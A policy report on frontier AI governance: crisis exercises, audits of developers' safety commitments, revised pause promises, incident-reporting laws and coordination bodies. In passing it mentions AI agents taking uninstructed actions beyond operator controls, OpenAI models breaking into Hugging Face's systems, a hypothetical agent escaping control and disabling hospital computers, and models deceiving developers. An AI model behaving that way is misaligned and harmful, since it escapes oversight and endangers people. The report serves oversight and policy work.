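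These findings depend partly on the script. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first half, so players predictably asked for faster ways to identify attackers. Their failure to name a workable shutdown procedure is more informative, because nothing in the script prevented them from naming one. The players were also less senior than their roles suggest. Of the 50 people in the four groups, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and one group of 12 included only one current or former official. Real cabinet members might know of powers and plans that the analysts did not.

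RAND's *Infinite Potential* series also included seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, about a Chinese campaign to exploit American anger over AI and jobs. The campaign escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again took too long to decide who was responsible. State and local officials might have faced the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommended naming in advance who should lead when a campaign crosses jurisdictions.

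European officials had similar trouble with a more familiar kind of crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model backed and funded by the state, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for calling this a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. By contrast, an American reactor operator has a list of readings for deciding within fifteen minutes whether to declare an emergency.

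The officials also could not assess the model independently, so they had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. The state's investment made restricting FlowGPT harder, because doing so meant admitting a mistake and damaging a company the state had promoted. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was then of little use, so the officials turned to protecting the systems that criminals might attack.

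In RAND's games, it was unclear who should decide when a series of incidents becomes a crisis, whose assessment of a model to trust, and who can order private companies to switch off their machines. More discussion among players cannot settle this. A legislature or a head of government has to assign these responsibilities, and the games do not oblige either one to respond.

RAND is considering giving future players a ready-made response plan or a quick way to trace the attack. If it randomly assigned some groups to play without these aids, it could learn whether a plan improves decisions or only makes players more confident. The hundreds of games reported in RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* are enough for such a comparison.

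Exercises held by CISA led to a common procedure. In June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft site in Virginia for a four-hour exercise, in which they responded to a simulated attack involving an AI system. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. Testing a draft with its intended users is a sensible way to find unclear instructions while they are still easy to change. But the playbook is voluntary and mainly concerns sharing information about cyber incidents, so it does not specify who could order a shutdown.

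AI developers hold exercises of their own, though outsiders know little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare, but said it does not regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. That may be prudent for a company, but it does not help restore essential services.

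In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommended that developers run drills for incidents in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that breach their operator's controls. The drills should cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should also set criteria for scoring an incident's severity, but the agencies list this among the areas needing further work, so two companies could still grade the same incident differently. The guidance is voluntary, and a developer could follow its advice on drills by having an employee play the government official who receives the report. That would test whether its staff know whom to call, but not whether the real official would answer or know what to do next.

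## Audits of what AI developers have promised and kept

AI developers have been making public promises about dangerous models since 2023, so auditors can now compare several years of promises with what the companies did. Some of these promises are general pledges to behave responsibly. Others are if-then commitments, which ought to be easier to check because they name both a capability and how the company will respond to it.

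### From a capability to a safeguard

Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic tests its models for this ability and brings in outside testers where it thinks this appropriate. Its experts describe the results in a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors.

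Anthropic promises to maintain a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for models over the threshold. If someone asks such a model how to make a nerve agent, a separate program called a classifier should recognise the request and block the answer. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

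According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The safeguards were ready, so the company released the model with them in place. An if-then commitment can work without delaying a release if the developer prepares early enough.

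The test for the threshold is the weak point, because Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests it will use or what result would count as "significantly" helping. It expects any such details to go out of date. Its executives therefore have to decide whether they have reached the threshold without the fixed readings that an American reactor operator has.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

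In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of promises, eight commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on what their models could do. But the announcement did not specify what a company should do if a test found something dangerous. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

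In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 that set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts twelve companies that kept the promise to publish, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and names six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It omits two other signatories, IBM and Samsung.

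*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made a separate pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to maintain if-then frameworks.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, audited the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave each company one point for every indicator its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

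OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, Apple came last with 13, and the average was 53. Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this commitment, and none earned full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for it as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another, but only the lower figure matches the scores they report for individual companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

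The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got those points because they made no such products. Vague wording inflated other scores. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

A company could have kept a commitment and still scored zero, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company might have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Points don't show that the commitments changed what companies did, since a company may have been doing the same thing already. For example, every company reported its models' capabilities, but this also advertises the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what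 counts as fulfilment and require companies to report on their progress, perhaps after six months.

### Grading the frameworks

METR's survey compares what AI companies wrote in their safety frameworks, including their conditions for halting development, but does not grade the frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria but does not apply them to real frameworks.

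Lily Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI did the most detailed grading, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four areas, which were how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, how it reduces them and who is in charge. One researcher scored the first three areas and another the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

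The median score was 18 per cent. The table shows the results for five leading developers, with their scores from the White House audit. Its last column describes the versions that Stelling and colleagues graded, some of which the companies have since replaced.

| Developer | White House audit | Framework score | What the graded framework promised about stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | Pause training of more capable models; withdraw a released model as a last resort |
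| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | "Halt further development" at the highest threshold |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Stop if safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | No clear, binding commitment |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

Meta's condition could excuse even a very dangerous model, because the model would not "uniquely enable" an attack that a rival's model already made possible. xAI's promise applies only if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", and even then the company only "may" act.

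The criteria are demanding because they draw on methods that nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop. But a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each point would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore write much stronger frameworks without waiting for new research. The biggest gap was in governance, where the best existing provisions would earn 75 per cent and the median company scored 20 per cent. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 per cent, but SaferAI helped to write its framework, so that score calls for some caution.

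The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, grades companies' safety work more broadly, including their research and conduct. In its December 2025 index, no company scored higher than C+.

### What a score can miss

An audit of documents will underrate a company with careful staff and a vague framework, and overrate one whose staff ignore an impressive framework. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of cyber capability. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

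Graders can also reward a bad rule, since a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is set far too high to catch a dangerous model. They mark a company down for writing "may" instead of "will", even if it is being honest about what it can promise.

The choice of evidence can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta had made more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, a project that also considered the companies' wider conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Both results could be right because they measure different things.

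Some failures are visible only from inside a company and can't be discovered by reading its policy. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The second fault matters more, because a poorly conducted test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal.

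Outside auditors with access to a company's records could do better. G42 has promised annual audits of its compliance. Anthropic commissions a review about once a year, but limits it to whether the company followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the required executives signed a risk report without judging whether they should have. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic has since promised reviewers of its risk reports wide freedom to publish, except for confidential information, but these reviews are required only in certain cases.

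### Rewriting the promise to pause

Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed what they promise to do when a model becomes too dangerous. Anthropic's original promise, as given in the table, comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI.

| Company and date | Promise to stop | Exception for rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause development and deployment if safeguards for the next level are not ready | Anthropic may revise the policy |
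| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pause training of more capable models if safeguards are inadequate | "Might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer lacks them |
| Anthropic, February 2026 onwards | Delay highly capable models in two situations that depend on rivals | Built into the promise |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Do not deploy a model above "medium" risk after safeguards, or develop one further above "high" | None as explicit as the 2025 clause |
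| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Halt further development" at the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards | May adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

Anthropic weakened a smaller promise before its main one. In 2023 it undertook to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would understand the next level of risk before reaching it. It dropped this requirement in March 2025, two months before Claude Opus 4 became its first ASL-3 model. When Obsolete asked about the change, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define ability thresholds for the next level, but that policy did not include the early-warning tests the company had originally promised.

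In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks every developer should do, and says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that careless developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the unconditional promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

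Anthropic replaced its earlier commitment with two conditional promises to delay, which apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

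Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build such models. If both rivals have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them. If one is careless, neither promise applies, and Anthropic may go ahead with weaker safeguards than it recommends for the industry. It can still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so. But it has made no commitment for a close race with one careless competitor, which is when the public most needs one.

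The second promise resembles Birch's offer to hold back if Alder does. It could help in an assurance game, but it would work better if a rival could tell when it applied. Anthropic decides what counts as strong evidence about its competitors' secret work.

Defenders of the revision can argue that a company gains nothing from a promise everyone expects it to break, and that the new policy is more honest. The new policy also requires more disclosure, since Anthropic must publish its reasons when it concludes that a model's benefits justify the risks. Both the board and the Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on how much risk other companies are already creating.

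Critics see the same change as a retreat. Mengesha had already described Anthropic's earlier exception for cases where rivals were careless as a relaxation of its commitments, not an improvement in safety. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. If each company may relax its safeguards because another has, all of them can end up with weak safeguards without breaking their own policies.

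Any version of Anthropic's policy has the problem that it is easy to rewrite. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic issued nine versions, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were minor or added safeguards, and Anthropic keeps a public log of them. Still, the policy requires no delay comparable to the two years that Kydland and Prescott suggested for changes to rules.

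### OpenAI's escape clause

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it argued in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would increasingly depend on having the right real-world safeguards. The revision also added the exception for rivals, which AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* attributes to growing competitive pressure.

OpenAI said that before using the exception it would confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to match the worst competitor. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, and if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI's could be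 stronger and still very weak.

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the new version with a more sensible structure and better coverage of models that OpenAI uses internally. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. If so, the company might never need the escape clause, since it could declare its existing safeguards sufficient.

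### Models delayed or withheld

The clearest known case of a developer pausing work because of a trigger it set itself is OpenAI's handling of its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It acted on a preliminary result without waiting for proof, as Karnofsky recommends.

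By 18 August the pause had stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on OpenAI models meant for release, and the company was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind (The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

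OpenAI took these measures partly because of the threshold and partly because other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both that incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it would have paused because of the threshold alone.

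OpenAI was also rewriting its framework just as its models were reaching the thresholds. The changes it announced in August moved towards stricter safeguards, but it could also loosen its rules at such a moment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and set out the safeguards it would need for release. The episode shows that a trigger interrupted training and research, but not that OpenAI would withhold a finished model indefinitely if the safeguards proved inadequate.

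Developers have also held back finished models without publicly naming a threshold as the reason. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model and also postponed the general release of some advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these models had not met the standards the company considered necessary for more capable systems (Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*).

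Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement, and he called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The decision is therefore better evidence of restraint than a high score for a written policy. But a rival or government trying to predict Anthropic's next decision would need to know which standard the models had failed, and whether the company would apply it again if a competitor were about to overtake it.

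## The rules and meeting places that now exist for frontier AI

When Anthropic and OpenAI held back models in 2026, each decided for itself how much to tell outsiders. Developers have less choice about reporting an accident, because California, New York and the European Union have created notification duties for AI incidents. Companies and governments have also set up several places to meet. Each of these arrangements can be described by what triggers it, whom a party must tell and how fast, who convenes the parties, and what happens to a party that ignores it.

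### Reporting an incident

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a code of practice from July 2025 sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show the European Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act, which is mandatory.

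| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | Largely the same | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
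| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

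Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and permanently disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. The developer is subject to all three regimes and learns of all this at noon on 1 March 2027. If other patients are in imminent danger, California gives the developer until noon on 2 March to alert a suitable public authority. The first EU deadline falls on 3 March, New York's at noon on 4 March, and California's ordinary deadline on 16 March.

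If the hospital's backup system took over and nobody was harmed, the developer would still have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU. In California, it would probably have to report only if the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. American reactor operators, by contrast, must declare an "unusual event" even when no radiation has escaped. If a law mostly requires reports only after people are injured, many near misses that other companies could learn from will go unreported.

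As with outbreaks, all three deadlines run only from when the developer learns of the incident. After the first report, the code requires updates every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

None of the three regimes requires the body that receives a report to bring anyone together. California's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary every year. But it has no duty to warn another hospital that uses the same agent, or a rival developer whose agents might have the same fault.

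A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would risk a $600 million fine under the EU's 3 per cent rule, 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission gained the power to impose the EU fines in August 2026. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost more than the fine.

California's law also makes some voluntary promises enforceable, because it lets the state's attorney general seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore hold Anthropic to its current policy but not to its 2023 promise to pause.

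California may go further. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for wider incident reporting and for verified procedures to shut down dangerous models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Players in RAND's crisis games could not tell who had the power to shut down dangerous systems, and this proposal would make that clear in California. These are still only recommendations, but Newsom has already signed two laws that would help the state check what companies report. One covers independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors.

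### Warnings between developers

Developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models' safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse the models, and newly discovered capabilities that could endanger the public.

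A member of the Forum that discovers a new jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, can warn the others, as banks and power companies can through their information-sharing centres. But the Forum has announced no deadline for sending a warning and no penalty for withholding one. Outsiders also cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether any prevented harm.

Members also need to describe problems in the same terms. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a common framework for jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. It plans to revise the framework as attackers develop new techniques. A common description would help a company judge how urgent another company's warning is, just as Upton and Lowford needed one scale for leaks. It would not oblige the company to act.

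### Government testers

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others before and after release, according to the OECD. Its American counterpart signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

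These arrangements are triggered by a new model rather than an accident. They give government experts a chance to find dangerous capabilities before the public can use the model, and to get to know the people they would call in a crisis. But the companies take part voluntarily, and neither institute can block a release.

An international network has linked such institutes since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests so that two countries are less likely to reach different conclusions about the same model just because they tested it differently.

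In 2025 the members disagreed about the network's name. The AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports that the United States wanted to replace "Safety" with "Standards" and Britain wanted "Security", while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted no change. That December the network settled on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work fairly well. The network has no notification duty or emergency procedure, and China is not a member.

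### A review framework that outsiders cannot read

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before release. The order also created a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. The White House had scrapped an earlier version in May, and The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed mandatory testing for 90 days.

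The director of the National Security Agency helps decide which models qualify for review. Newsday quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, calling this a "dangerous precedent" because the government could use the policy against companies it was clashing with. Anthropic, for example, was in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. A company in that position might hesitate to hand over its newest model, even if it had no objection to the tests.

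Officials finished the detailed framework by the order's 1 August deadline, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. On 4 August they reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but the White House would not publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

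The government could reasonably keep some of the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen, and an enemy could learn what the government is unable to detect. But it could still publish the types of model the framework covers, the timetable and the people responsible. Without this information, a hospital or power company cannot tell whether a model skipped the review because it fell below the threshold or because its developer declined to take part. The framework hides what Mengesha calls the trigger and the decision logic from most of the people who would have to respond.

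### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should then make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

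Two weeks later, Londoño's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) discussed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is another name for the Accord. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives that phrase as the Accord's title, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the same six companies as its signatories.

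The Accord provides little for emergencies. Its layers are meant to operate all the time, so no particular event triggers them, and the reports go to the company's own board. It sets no deadline for telling a government or another company about an incident. It creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Critics doubt that the Accord will change much. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word text uses "should" throughout, and argues that the six companies already have these safeguards. If Congress later turned the Accord into law, the six would have written rules that suited them, while smaller rivals would have to build the same safeguards from scratch. The concern about competition is fair, but the signatories are less alike than this argument suggests. The xAI framework that SaferAI graded said only that the company "may" shut down a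 dangerous system, so an independent audit could make more difference at xAI than at Anthropic.

Londoño suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public, might punish a company that broke its promise. The FTC is already investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and others disclose and contain risks, according to AI Central. But it would have trouble proving that a company had broken a promise that only lists what the company "should" do.

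Compliance with the Accord has since become somewhat easier to check. On 3 December administration officials and the signatories met and agreed on deadlines. SpaceX represented xAI, which it owns. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. Anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline, provided it does so publicly. But the announcement included no penalty for missing a deadline, and a company could meet every deadline with a lenient auditor and low standards.

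The most useful part may be a promise to "meet regularly" to set standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this could be more important than the four layers, partly because it may ease companies' fears of antitrust law. Regular meetings would give the companies a standing venue that includes xAI and Nvidia, neither of which helped to found the Frontier Model Forum. Its usefulness in an emergency would depend on who attends and whether they have the authority to act between meetings.

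The government has also created its own venue. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Its first task is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which would be by about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The force brings together several of the parties Mengesha wants in one place, but the White House has not announced a role for it in running the response to an incident.

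### A standards body still in planning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also want a body that would set common safety standards. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed a mostly industry-funded organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

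Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety group, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. One news aggregator has since reported a launch, but as of 5 December neither the companies nor an established news outlet appears to have confirmed it, so the authority is best regarded as a plan.

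The plan includes common rules for reporting safety incidents, which the Accord lacks. It would also accredit outside auditors and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, according to 李's (2026) Chinese summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. The planners had not decided who could join, whether the authority would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some of them thought had too few resources. They did not expect the authority's first evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although these companies could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough.

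Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned standards authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the business, and it answers to a federal regulator. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but that effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Without a law that requires developers to join, the authority could expel a member but could not stop it from selling models. Developers might still follow its standards if customers or insurers insisted on them.

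Rivals suspect the motives of the companies behind it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who would write the safeguards, not to the safeguards themselves. A body that left out Cohere and the developers of open models could not coordinate a response to an incident involving their systems.

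### The Paris Call

France announced the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. Cohere, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and five other companies signed it, along with the governments of France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The stated aims include preventing failures from spreading and working out collective responses.

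The Paris Call comes closer than any other voluntary arrangement here to what Mengesha wants, because it joins warning to a promised action and involves governments as well as companies. The declaration, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But a promise to act when things go wrong requires a definition of what counts as going wrong, and it is also unclear how anyone would enforce the Call. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the Call lacked enforcement power. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed.

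### China's emergency planning

China has added AI to its general system for handling disasters. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, covers AI safety alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That April, President Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of its risks and respond to emergencies. Officials can therefore use an existing chain of command in an AI emergency rather than create one during the crisis. But the plan does not specify which AI capability or event should trigger a response.

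China's rules on cybersecurity incidents are more exact than the Western rules on AI and require much faster reporting. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. These duties would probably apply if an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, but probably not if a model helped someone design a dangerous virus, because that need not involve a network failure. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues propose that regulators require if-then frameworks, which would help fill this gap because they start from what a model can do.

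### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a channel to communicate about dangerous incidents. The channel would resemble the Cold War hotlines and would be most valuable when an accident looks like an attack. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital without orders, Washington could explain this before Beijing retaliated.

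The agreement left most of the working details open, and experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA differed on what might trigger a message between the two governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. If unauthorised access were the trigger, the two sides might exchange messages often, which would give them practice using the channel but also reveal more about each country's models. If they focused on the incidents Chan described, they would exchange fewer messages, and some would come after the harm had occurred.

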